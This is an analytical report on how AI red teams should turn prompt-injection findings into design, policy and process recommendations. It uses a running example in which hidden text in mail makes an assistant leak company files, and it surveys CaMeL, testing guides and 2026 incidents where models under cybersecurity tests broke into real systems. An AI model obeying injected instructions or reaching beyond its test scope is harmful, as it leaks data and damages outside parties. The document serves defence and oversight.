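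A permission rule can also fail because it covers the wrong thing. Suppose the red team recommends that the assistant never attach a file to an outgoing message after reading outside mail. This would stop all five attacks in the report, but an attacker could still tell the assistant to open the file and paste its contents into the body of the reply. A better rule would take away the assistant's access to the files, or at least stop it from sending their contents in any form.

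Separation means that one model reads outside mail but has no tools, while a second model chooses actions but never receives the mail. Any data passed between them must be limited to narrow values, such as a date, an amount, or one of six categories of request. If the first model passes on a free-text summary, that summary can include the attacker's instruction.

Asking for confirmation only before actions that the company can't reverse keeps the number of prompts down. An employee can delete a bad draft or move a misfiled message, but nobody can retrieve a file once it has reached an outsider. The sending software should write the prompt and show the real recipient and file name. If the model writes it, an injected instruction could make a leak look like a routine reply to a customer.

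Even a well-designed prompt is a weaker protection than the other two. Schell described military systems in which a person had to review computer output before releasing it at a lower classification. He wrote that a reviewer facing large volumes had little chance of spotting secret material included by accident, and that the review might really serve to shift liability from the designers to the users. Approval fatigue puts the company's employees in a similar position.

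Testers should also tell the owner which attacks the recommended change would not stop and which legitimate tasks it would block. With separate models, for instance, a stranger's message could still give the assistant a false date or amount. If its permissions were reduced, the assistant could no longer look up an order in the company's files to answer a customer's question. An engineer who knows this can decide whether the change is worth making, or find another design that blocks the same attacks.

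### Design patterns and CaMeL

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) turn these ideas into more general designs for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees with the current class of models, so they ask which more limited agents could do useful work and still resist prompt injection.

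Their patterns share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. This is much stricter than making such an action unlikely, and it means the agent can no longer perform arbitrary tasks.

Anderson's panel had accepted a similar trade-off. It thought that users with different clearances could safely share an existing machine if the machine only answered database queries, but the same machine could not be secure once users could write their own programs on it.

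The company could apply the principle to the mail assistant in several ways. In a very strict version, the model turns the employee's request into one action from a fixed list, such as "show unread mail from this sender", and never sees the result. In a looser version, the model chooses all its steps before it opens any outside mail, so a hidden instruction could distort a summary but couldn't add a step that sends a file. Whether this is good enough depends on what the company counts as consequential. If the accounts department reads in a distorted summary that a supplier has changed its bank details, the company could lose more than it would from most leaked files.

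CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a more elaborate design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It allows a wider range of tasks by checking data as well as actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the March budget to the address in Anna's latest message.

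1. A privileged model sees the employee's request but not the message. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the message, extract the address, fetch the budget, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads Anna's message and extracts the address. It can't issue instructions to the first model.
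4. The interpreter stores the address and the budget with labels, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy examines the action, the values involved and their labels, and either allows or denies it.

The first three steps stop hidden text from adding an action to the plan, so they would have stopped the original attack on the mail assistant. They follow an earlier idea of Willison's for keeping the planner away from untrusted content. They aren't enough, because an attacker can also corrupt the data in a correct plan. If Anna's message quotes a stranger's mail at the bottom, hidden text there might get the quarantined model to return the stranger's address. The plan is still to send the budget to the extracted address, as the employee asked. The labels let the policy catch this, because the stranger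 isn't allowed to read the budget.

The same policy would block a genuine address if it belonged to a new outside accountant whom nobody had yet added to the list of readers. Someone at the company has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Staff will ask for exceptions to policies that are too strict, while overly loose ones will allow files to leak.

CaMeL is also less useful when the right plan depends on what a message contains. "Send Anna the budget" is easy to plan in advance, but "Deal with whatever Anna needs" is not, because the model that makes the plan can't read Anna's message. Many people would want a mail assistant mainly for requests of the second kind. The company could let the assistant propose a new plan after reading the message and have the employee approve it, but this brings back the weaknesses of confirmation.

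Later work has found problems in the design itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans inherit features of Python that make them hard to analyse in advance, including a program's ability to inspect itself and errors that change the order in which it runs. These features also prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state the order in which events may occur, to verify plans before they run. An owner who adopts a published design should expect to revise it, much as Honeywell had to revise its corrections to Multics.

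Designs of this kind still have a large practical advantage for a company that buys its model from a supplier. CaMeL works as a layer around the model, so the company can use it without retraining the model or seeing its internals. CaMeL is also more precise than a sandbox, which restricts a program to certain system functions. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes, a sandbox that permits outgoing mail will let an injected prompt send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks where the data came from and who may read it, so the company can refuse that message and still send others.

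### How much an outsider can know

The objection that outside testers know too little to choose a remedy is especially strong when the remedy is a change to the architecture. The best-known precedent supports outside testers less than it seems to, because Karger and Schell had both worked on MIT's Multics development team. They knew the system they wanted to restructure far better than a tester who has only spent a week sending messages to an inbox.

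But a tester who recommends only a limit mainly needs to know what text reaches the model, what tools the model can use, and what stands between the two. A successful attack reveals much of this. When the mail assistant sends out a file because a stranger told it to, the tester has shown that a path runs from outside text to the company's files and back out, and that nothing on it stopped the attack. The tester may still be wrong about the details. For example, the company may already use two models, and the instruction may have passed between them in a summary. Recommending that the company separate the models would then be useless, but recommending that it cut the path would still be correct.

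Knowing the system well doesn't guarantee a good remedy either. Schell describes an organisation that handled intelligence data and put substantial effort into fixing GCOS after a tiger team broke into the Pentagon's version. Its staff were confident in the fixes, but the tiger team easily got around them. The staff presumably understood their installation better than the testers did, but the testers had a better idea of how the fixes would fail.

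Sinha and colleagues describe a sensible division of work in conventional red teaming. The red team demonstrates the vulnerability and argues for how serious it is, and the host organisation works with the red team to develop and carry out the mitigations. For the mail assistant, the red team and the engineers could probably work out in an afternoon which parts of the path the company can cut. The case for detailed design advice is much weaker for a bounty hunter, who submits a form and doesn't meet the engineers.

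### When defence in depth means something

Another complaint is that design advice often amounts to "use defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend it for insecure models. This advice is so general that a red team could put it in every report, and no result would prove it wrong.

The advice becomes useful when it specifies which layer should stop an attack after another has failed, and why. Suppose the company has two filters, each of which misses 10% of malicious messages. If their misses were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if both filters were trained on similar examples, a rewording that gets past one will often get past the other, and the share that gets past both could be close to 10%. A third filter of the same kind may add little protection. A rule that denies the assistant access to files while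 it handles outside mail, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

The three conditions that Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor are a good test of such a rule. First, nobody can tamper with it, so the model must not be able to change the permissions or mark a stranger's message as internal. Second, it runs every time. A check on the mail tool alone would miss files that the assistant might be able to send out through a calendar invitation or a shared link. Third, it is small enough to check completely, which may be true of a few dozen lines of permission code but not of a language model.

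Monitoring can also be a useful layer of defense if the report specifies what to look for. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed attempts to use tools may reveal the attackers early. The red team could list the tool calls from its own unsuccessful runs, and the company could set an alert for them.

### What the limits cost

The most serious objection is that these designs make systems less useful. Nobody has a general answer to it, and the Air Force's experience suggests that the lost capability and added expense can be large. In the 1970s, handling secret data safely meant giving each level of classification its own computer or its own hours, or clearing every user for everything on the machine. Schell, a strong advocate of better security, wrote that such restrictions caused "a substantial degradation of capability". When one major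 system failed to provide the promised separation between users, large Air Force sites had to clear many people and spend millions of dollars on extra equipment.

The restrictions also created new risks. Clearing more people for secret material made it more likely that one of them would be untrustworthy. Similarly, if the mail assistant refuses to handle files, some employees may copy them into a public chatbot that the company doesn't control, and the red team's recommendation will have made the leak harder to detect.

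A red team can't decide whether a restriction is worth the disruption, but it can help the company estimate how much there would be. The company could run the proposed rule for two weeks in a mode that records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. If the assistant sent 4,000 messages in that time and the rule would have stopped 40, most of them from one team, the decision would be much easier than if it would have stopped 1,500.

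The answer will often differ between departments, so the company needn't choose a single rule. The legal team could confirm every file before the assistant sends it. The sales department could let the assistant send files without confirmation, but only from a folder of material meant for customers and only to addresses already in its records. Sales staff would keep most of the convenience. An attacker who had taken over a customer's mailbox could still obtain anything in that folder, so the company would have to keep confidential prices out of it.

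## The case for recommending changes to policy and organisation

A design change protects one system. Suppose the company restricts its mail assistant and the leaks stop. Eight months later, another team releases an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices, opens the accounts folder and emails payment queries. A stranger's text can steer this one too, because the company hasn't changed how it approves permissions.

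Those who favour recommending policy changes argue that a technical weakness often results from an earlier decision. Someone may have approved a permission or skipped a test, or the person who saw the problem may have had no power to stop the release. A red team that recommends only a new architecture leaves the company free to make the same decision again. The red team should therefore also recommend changes to the rules, duties, release process or staffing behind the weakness.

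### Red teaming the decisions

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a broad case for examining the organisation. It separates micro-level red teaming, which tests a model, from macro-level red teaming, which covers a system's whole life in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and have the owner state what the system must never do. During maintenance, it would check whether incident procedures written for ordinary IT would work when an AI system fails.

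The paper's central question is what "we" did, or didn't do, that could lead to failure under real conditions. The word "we" reflects the exercise the paper describes, which is collaborative and blameless and includes managers and lawyers as well as engineers. This is quite different from an outside tester judging management. The paper also accepts that an organisation needn't address every risk identified.

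Its six recommendations are to study how components interact, combine red teaming with ordinary testing, build shared channels for disclosing flaws, pass information between the macro and micro levels, model threats that arise only from combinations, and keep watching for changes in behaviour. Passing information between levels is the most useful of these for the mail assistant. After the 18 leaks, the company should check every other product with similar permissions. In the other direction, a tester who learns that sales staff send hundreds of files a day would know to test a busy account.

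None of the six specifies who should approve a permission or stop a release, so the paper does more to justify an inquiry into the organisation than to guide what a red team recommends afterwards. It also reports no trial of its framework. It acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI, and that its approach needs organisational changes and tools that developers have not yet built.

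The paper criticises many companies for red teaming only what they have already built. For the mail assistant, the easiest time to ask about permissions was before anyone connected the inbox to the file store. By the time the red team starts testing, employees already rely on the connection and a manager has probably announced it.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

The owner of the mail assistant defined a successful attack as one in which a company file leaves without an employee's request. That definition protects the company, but it doesn't cover a customer whose complaint the assistant summarises wrongly, or an employee who would rather the assistant didn't read messages about their health. The red team could run thousands of attacks without finding a problem that affects either of them.

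In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) studied who gets to make such choices. Their report, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. Singh and colleagues ask whose interests a test protects, who defines problematic behaviour, and whether the public is something to secure or a resource to use. The last question is fair to put to any company that invites the public to attack its model, since participants do useful work and may never hear what the company did with it. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds Data & Society, one of the report's main observations is that red teaming can be more effective when it shapes systems still in development.

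In practice, customers and staff would help write the scope of a security test. Customers know which of their details would hurt them if a stranger got hold of them, and testers need that information to rate severity, even though customers can't say which permissions an assistant should have. Before testing starts, a company could ask a few customers and a staff representative to comment on the list of unacceptable outcomes, which takes an afternoon or two.

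Two of the three people who wrote *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, so the two works are less independent than they look. Interviews can show how people practise red teaming and what worries them about it, but not that involving a wider range of participants leads to fewer failures.

### From the sent file to the missing review

Root cause analysis connects a finding to a policy recommendation by asking repeatedly what made the previous step possible. For the mail assistant, it might go like this:

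| Question | Answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did a file leave the company? | Yes, in 18 of 60 runs | Outgoing-mail records |
| Why did the assistant send it? | It followed hidden text in a stranger's message | Logs of its actions, and 60 more runs using the same message without the hidden text |
| Why was it able to? | It could read outside mail, open any company file and send mail outside | The permission settings, and a test with one permission removed |
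| Who allowed this combination? | Three managers each approved one permission over five months | Change requests, with names and dates |
| Why did nobody object? | No rule required anyone to review the permissions together | The written release procedure, interviews with the people who follow it, and records of other releases |

A red team can usually answer the first two questions from its own test. The third requires the company's settings, and the last two require internal records and people willing to talk.

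The last answer is the easiest to get wrong. If the red team finds no record of a permission review, there may have been no rule requiring one, a manager may have skipped it to meet a deadline, or nobody may have written down the result. In the second case, the company needs a release system that blocks any release without a review. In the third, the reviewer saw the combination of permissions and accepted it, so the company needs a better-informed reviewer. If the red team wrongly assumes there was no rule and recommends a new review, the company may end up with two ineffective reviews.

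The team should also ask whether the missing review would have prevented the leak. A reviewer who had never heard of prompt injection would have seen three ordinary features and approved them. The recommendation therefore has to include the question the reviewer must answer, such as whether text from outside the company can reach a tool that sends anything out. To test the question, the company could mix the three original requests with a dozen harmless ones, give them to someone who doesn't know about the leak, and see whether that person picks out the dangerous combination.

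Another chain of causes starts with 18 files leaving the company without any employee noticing, and it leads to a different manager and a recommendation about monitoring. Either chain can also go on almost indefinitely. For example, there was no review because the security team had two people, and it had two people because the board had cut its budget, and so on up to the state of the economy. It is sensible to stop at the last cause that the red team has evidence for and the owner can do something about.

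### The Exchange Online review

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a good precedent for recommending changes to how an organisation is managed. The board was a joint government and industry body that investigated major security incidents. In May and June 2023, attackers it linked to China broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

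The attackers had a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Such a key signs the tokens that mail systems accept as proof of login, so anyone holding it can forge a login. Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. It had automated key replacement in its business system but still replaced keys by hand in its older consumer system. In 2021, after manual replacement contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys. A separate flaw then let the attackers use the consumer key to access business accounts.

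A vulnerability report could have listed the old key and the flaw in checking tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board went further and concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It recommended that the chief executive and board of directors focus directly on that culture, publish a reform plan with specific timelines, and hold senior officers accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider giving new cloud features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

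The board gave seven grounds of varying strength for its conclusion. The comparison with other cloud providers is probably the most persuasive. Those companies maintained controls that Microsoft lacked, so it is hard to argue that the controls were impractical. Another ground concerns a human decision rather than a technical fault. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its published explanation of how the key was stolen was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions. The sixth ground is a different intrusion, which the board hadn't investigated. The seventh is the importance of Microsoft's products to national security, which is a reason to expect a high standard but doesn't show whether Microsoft met it.

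An organisational cause can be clearer than the technical one. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses but never established how the attackers obtained the key. The board could still support its recommendations, because if Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been useless in 2023 however the attackers got it, although they might have stolen a newer one.

The board had evidence that few red teams could expect to get. It interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully, with briefings and written answers. The board was also investigating a real intrusion, including how the company had responded to it.

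### Two AI developers trace their own failures

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to explain how tests of their models' hacking abilities had reached other organisations' real systems. Both published the causes and the resulting changes, so their accounts show what a policy recommendation for an AI developer might contain.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access but, unknown to either company, the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic lists several checks that could have helped, including validating every internet path before the tests began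 and monitoring the logs as they ran. It also says it will approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible, following the practice of blameless postmortems, which look for causes rather than someone to blame. This is sensible when a fault lies between two organisations, because each could otherwise wait for the other to act.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a more general cause: the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had done so despite a large security effort, begun in April, that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job. By its own account, Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by third parties.

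After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations. It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should verify network isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, state what is in scope, and monitor runs live so they can stop any that go out of scope. Several of these measures are technical, but requiring a named organisation to carry them out before a test can start is a change in policy.

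In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, it concluded that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had contributed. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search missed. Anthropic looked in its training for the source of the biased reasoning but couldn't identify a single root cause. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, so the new rules for partners were justified under either diagnosis. Such recommendations are more useful than ones that depend on a single theory of the cause.

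OpenAI's case involved warnings that didn't reach the right people. In July, models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies technical causes, such as a credential that many test workloads shared. It also gives dates from which a reader can reconstruct how the company handled the early signs:

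- In late May, an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required.
- On July 5, another alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service. They repaired it over two days, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
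- Between July 11 and July 13, the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't understand the significance of what other staff had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident.

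OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff let the June run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to justify continuing.

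Anthropic and OpenAI both had a gap in how they protected evaluations. Anthropic's security effort missed them, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of model reasoning on the tests involved. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the highest risk. Asking how each company decided what to protect reveals this shared gap, which a list of vulnerabilities from either one would not have shown.

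These accounts are limited as evidence. Much of OpenAI's plan describes work in progress, and the company says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. IANS, a security advisory firm, finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), and thinks broader questions about standards and governance structures remain open. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, while METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour. But readers still depend mostly on OpenAI for information about how its managers handled the warnings.

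### What a technical test can show about management

Critics of policy recommendations can fairly point out that most red teams never see a change request. Even with its own staff and records, Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks, so an outsider with a week of access should be more cautious.

A test can produce some direct evidence about an organisation if the team plans for it. The red team can record how long files were leaking before anyone noticed, who responded to the alarm, and whether that person had the authority to switch the assistant off. If nobody noticed for a week, the team has a finding about monitoring without having to interview anyone.

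Testers need more access to support claims about decisions inside the company, and some outsiders appear to be getting it. Under the agreement for METR's investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic lets employees share confidential information with the investigators for an initial eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR researchers have since received the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that a further incident, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, led to a joint review by the institute and Anthropic on October 23. An ordinary contract for testing a mail assistant won't include such access or a joint review.

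A team without such access can make its recommendation conditional, for example by writing, "We saw no sign that anyone reviewed these three permissions together. If nobody did, require a review before the next release." The company can check within an hour whether such a review took place, and the red team hasn't claimed more than it knows.

### Testers with their own views on policy

Someone who thinks companies shouldn't connect AI to email will see any leak as support for that opinion. A firm that sells governance consulting has a commercial reason to find governance problems, which is another form of the independence problem. Policy advice leaves more room for both biases than a technical report does, because many policies could plausibly have prevented any given failure.

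The best safeguard is to require that each recommendation trace to a finding. The report should name the finding and give the steps that connect it to the recommendation, with evidence for each. "Review combined permissions before release" passes if the chain in the table holds. "Appoint a chief AI officer" fails unless the team can show that the leak happened because nobody had the authority such an officer would have. The Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendation that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge passes easily, because the State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that came only with a more expensive Microsoft licence.

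Anthropic's August post contains advice of both kinds. The requirement to verify network isolation follows from an open connection that nobody had checked. Anthropic also argues that the AI industry should adopt a coordinated mechanism for pacing development. That may be right, but it depends on the broader question of how quickly models are advancing compared with safety work, which a misconfigured test environment can't settle. In a red team's report, this recommendation would belong in a separate opinion section.

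Requiring each recommendation to trace back to an attack excludes some good advice. An experienced tester may notice, for example, that the company has no plan for replacing its only security engineer, even though none of the attacks involved that problem. The tester can mention it in a covering letter.

The rule also does not prevent bias in the findings, which depend on what the owner agreed to test. Even a report without policy recommendations reflects someone's view of which failures matter. If the mail test covers company files but not employees' private messages, the company has already made a policy choice, and the red team has accepted it.

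### Advice that nobody can check

No one can show that a company has ignored advice to improve its security culture. The Cyber Safety Review Board's main conclusion has this weakness, and the public plan with timelines only partly fixes it. Outsiders can see whether Microsoft met a date, but will find it much harder to tell whether its engineers now think differently about risk.

Narrower recommendations are easier to check if they specify who must do what, by when, and what record it will leave. Anyone with the logs can check OpenAI's 30-minute rule by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the pause. A permission review leaves a form for each release, so an auditor can pick ten releases and ask for their forms. Someone can check who has the authority to stop the mail assistant by telephoning the engineer on duty at three in the morning and asking.

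A company can follow a rule faithfully and get little from it, though. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the environments in which it trains its models, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and required every repaired one to pass a new certification. Even so, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A count of completed reviews would not have revealed these mistakes. The mail company could learn more by occasionally including a dangerous combination of permissions among the real requests and checking whether the reviewer objects.

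People also suspend rules that cause trouble. Microsoft had a procedure for replacing its consumer keys, but stopped using it after an outage. The decision may have been reasonable at the time, but the old key still worked two years later. A recommendation for a new procedure should therefore cover who may suspend it and what happens after they do. For an urgent release, the mail company could let a manager skip the permission review. The software would then withdraw the new permission after 14 days unless someone had completed the review.

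## How testing guides and laws divide the work between tester and owner

The company with the mail assistant can also divide the work so that the red team proposes remedies, the company's managers choose among them and carry them out, and someone checks the result. Several testing guides and the EU's rules for testing financial firms follow a version of this arrangement.

This division of work gives each decision to the people who know most about it, and the company gets advice on design and policy without letting an outsider run its systems. But when work passes from one side to the other, a recommendation in the testers' report can fail to reach the managers' plan, and a finished repair can go unchecked because each side assumed the other would check it.

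### Two reports and a plan

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), has the most detailed division of this kind. The guide is advice that organisations may adapt. The last five of its 15 steps cover what happens after the attacks.

In step 11, the testers analyse their results and ask the system's managers and security staff to confirm what each attack depended on. They also discuss the likely damage. If they have found something serious and urgent, they tell the people concerned without waiting for the report. Japan AISI wants both sides to agree before testing starts on whom to contact in that case.

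In step 12, the testers write their report. For each successful attack, they give the intent, the actual inputs and responses, why it counted as a success, the assumed risk to the system, and whether the system's operators noticed. They then add potential remedies and any other suggestions. Managers can review the report for factual errors. Japan AISI notes that the report's purpose is to establish facts, so the business impact is covered later.

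In step 13, the managers who develop and provide the system write a second, final report. They assess how the risks the testers described would affect the business, how likely a successful attack is, and whether staff could respond to one. They also set a direction for improvement and list candidate measures, considering how the system is running and when the service is due. For the mail assistant, the testers would report that a stranger obtained 18 files in 60 runs. The managers would add that the folder includes customer contracts and that the sales team needs outgoing mail in the last week of the quarter.

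In step 14, the managers turn the final report into an improvement plan. They discuss feasibility and timing with the security and information systems departments, and ask the risk department whether the measures are likely to reduce the business risk. They rank the work by urgency and risk, and then management approves the plan. Japan AISI recommends staging the measures as emergency, provisional and fundamental, and says managers should consider changes to the organisation and its procedures as well as to the system.

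This staging removes some of the disagreement over what a red team should recommend. The mail company could switch off sending today, require confirmation for outgoing files next week, and, within three months, separate the model that reads mail from the one that acts. The same plan could include the joint permission review. A point repair does little harm as an emergency measure if the plan also includes the design change, with a date and a person responsible for it, but it does more harm when the company treats the repair as the whole plan.

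In step 15, managers report on progress at management meetings and check the finished work. They can inspect the configuration, review documents or, "if necessary", run another red-teaming exercise. Japan AISI also recommends periodic red teaming once a system is in operation.

The institute published the first edition in September 2024 and version 1.10 in March 2025. Version 1.10 is still the latest edition on Japan AISI's official page for the guide, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). For the revision, the institute ran a red-teaming exercise on a system that looks up documents to answer questions, then published sample results, a sample testers' report and a sample final report, all in Japanese. The revision's last five steps are the same in substance as those in Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), so the exercise didn't lead the institute to change who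 does what.

### Where recommendations can get lost

The managers who write the final report are responsible for the system that failed. Their report is also the one that goes to senior management, and only if necessary. If the testers suggested cutting off the assistant's access to company files and the managers left that out, an executive who read only the final report wouldn't know about the suggestion. Step 13 doesn't require the managers to attach the testers' report or explain which suggestions they dropped. A one-page table listing each suggestion and what the managers decided would fix this with little extra work.

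The review for factual errors could cause similar trouble. A manager may consider "the assistant sent a file without authorisation" an error because the employee had agreed to let the assistant send mail, while the testers may consider it their main finding. Japan AISI does not say who should settle such a disagreement. The simplest solution is for the testers to keep their wording and print the manager's objection next to it.

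The red team also disbands once management has approved the plan, which may be before the company has built anything. One advantage is that a new team would probably do any later retest, and it would have no remedy of its own to defend. But engineers usually have their best questions while they are building. They may want to know whether a cheaper version of the rule would also have stopped the attack, and by then the testers are working for another client. The company could reserve a few days of the testers' time in the contract for these questions.

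The guide partly makes up for the loss in step 9, where testers save their inputs, logs and screenshots so that someone can reproduce the attacks after the repair. But step 15 lets managers check the configuration instead. That check would show that a rule against attaching files is switched on, but not whether an attacker can get around it.

The remedies that Japan AISI lists specifically for language model systems are a weaker part of the guide. They include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, a second model that screens inputs, a database for recognising attack prompts, and further training. The institute says that none of these reliably prevents threats and recommends combining them. But nothing on the list limits what the system is allowed to do once an attack has succeeded. A manager who chose only from this list would have only defences that depend on recognising the attack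 or on the model resisting it, although the guide's category of "fundamental" measures allows for better ones.

Finally, the institute wants organisations to keep the report under strict security, because attackers could use it. That risk mostly ends once users have patched an ordinary bug, but it may never end for prompt injection, because the vulnerability class stays open. An owner that waits for a complete fix before telling anyone could wait indefinitely. It can instead publish the vulnerability class, the consequences and the design change while withholding the working inputs.

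### What other guides assign

Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues wrote the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) for NIST, the US standards institute, in 2008. It covers conventional computer systems and calls for mitigation recommendations for each finding, drawing on root cause analysis. These can be technical, such as applying a patch, or non-technical, such as changing the organisation's process for managing patches, and they can include changes to policy and security architecture. The organisation then tracks the work in a plan with milestones and verifies it, for example by an audit or a retest. Those who want AI red teams to give advice about the organisation are therefore asking for something that has long been part of ordinary security testing.

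OWASP ends its general approach with an action plan, mitigation, a calculation of the remaining risk and a retest, but doesn't say who is responsible for any of these steps. This is flexible enough for a company that tests its own product, but a poor basis for a contract with an outside firm, which could reasonably think its job ends with the risk assessment.

OWASP also makes the owner's risk tolerance part of the test. Before testing prompt injection, testers set aside attacks whose risk the owner would accept, keeping them in case the context or the owner's risk tolerance changes. After a successful attack, they consider whether an alert and a quick response would reduce the harm enough for the system to pass. Both steps are sensible, but they mean that a pass can depend on a decision by the owner that the result doesn't show. If the mail company accepts the risk that strangers obtain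 marketing brochures, the report should record that and name the person who accepted it. OWASP also warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because it seldom occurred in testing.

The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, treats repair as part of the engagement. The last two of its eight phases are reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), an AI security company that contributed to the manual, described those phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment.

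In that draft, the reporting phase uses several measures that should remain comparable when the model changes, including the attack success rate and pass@k, which counts whether at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each message to the mail assistant has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 83%. The second figure is probably more useful to a manager, since an attacker can send five messages. The results also have to be clear to executives, engineers and compliance staff.

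The remediation phase pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, such as a monitoring rule. Successful attacks also become regression tests, which run automatically when developers change the software. NeuralTrust presents this as turning findings into lasting defence, and the tests will catch an old attack that starts working again after a model update. But pairing defences with individual exploits also favours fixing attacks one at a time. The mail company could pass a regression test for each of its five known attacks while a sixth succeeds in sending a file out. The test would be more useful if it failed whenever a file left without approval, whatever the message said.

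Sinha and colleagues list the duties of the host organisation and the red team. The host defines the scope and the outputs it wants, protects testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. The red team uses its experience to help shape the rules, follows them, and reports vulnerabilities as the disclosure policy requires. The host also establishes who will coordinate disclosure to other affected parties. If the host coordinates disclosure itself, it keeps the testers informed, and the testers should consider following up on its progress.

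This is the only one of these guides that gives testers something in return for their restraint. They may publish after a grace period, which puts pressure on an owner that would prefer to do nothing. But the listed duties don't include repairing or retesting the vulnerability. Although the accompanying text makes the host responsible for working with the red team on mitigations, a company that copied only the list into its contract could meet every duty without changing the mail assistant.

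| Guide | Who proposes the remedy | Who decides | Who retests | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AISI | Testers suggest measures; managers write the plan | Managers, with management's approval | Managers arrange a check, with new red teaming if necessary | Nothing by default; the report is confidential |
| SP 800-115 | Whoever analyses the findings, normally the assessors | The organisation | The organisation arranges an audit or retest | Nothing by default; reports are internal |
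| OWASP's general approach | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named, though a retest is one of the steps | Nothing specified |
| The draft manual, as NeuralTrust describes it | Nobody named; each exploit gets a detection measure | Nobody named | Automated regression tests | Nothing specified |
| Sinha and colleagues | The host, working with the red team | The host | Nobody named | Vulnerabilities, after a grace period |

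The guides agree most on including repair in the process and least on who checks it. A company that adopts any of them should name who will check the repairs before testing begins, because otherwise the retest will compete with the next product for funding.

### From inconsistent reports to detailed templates

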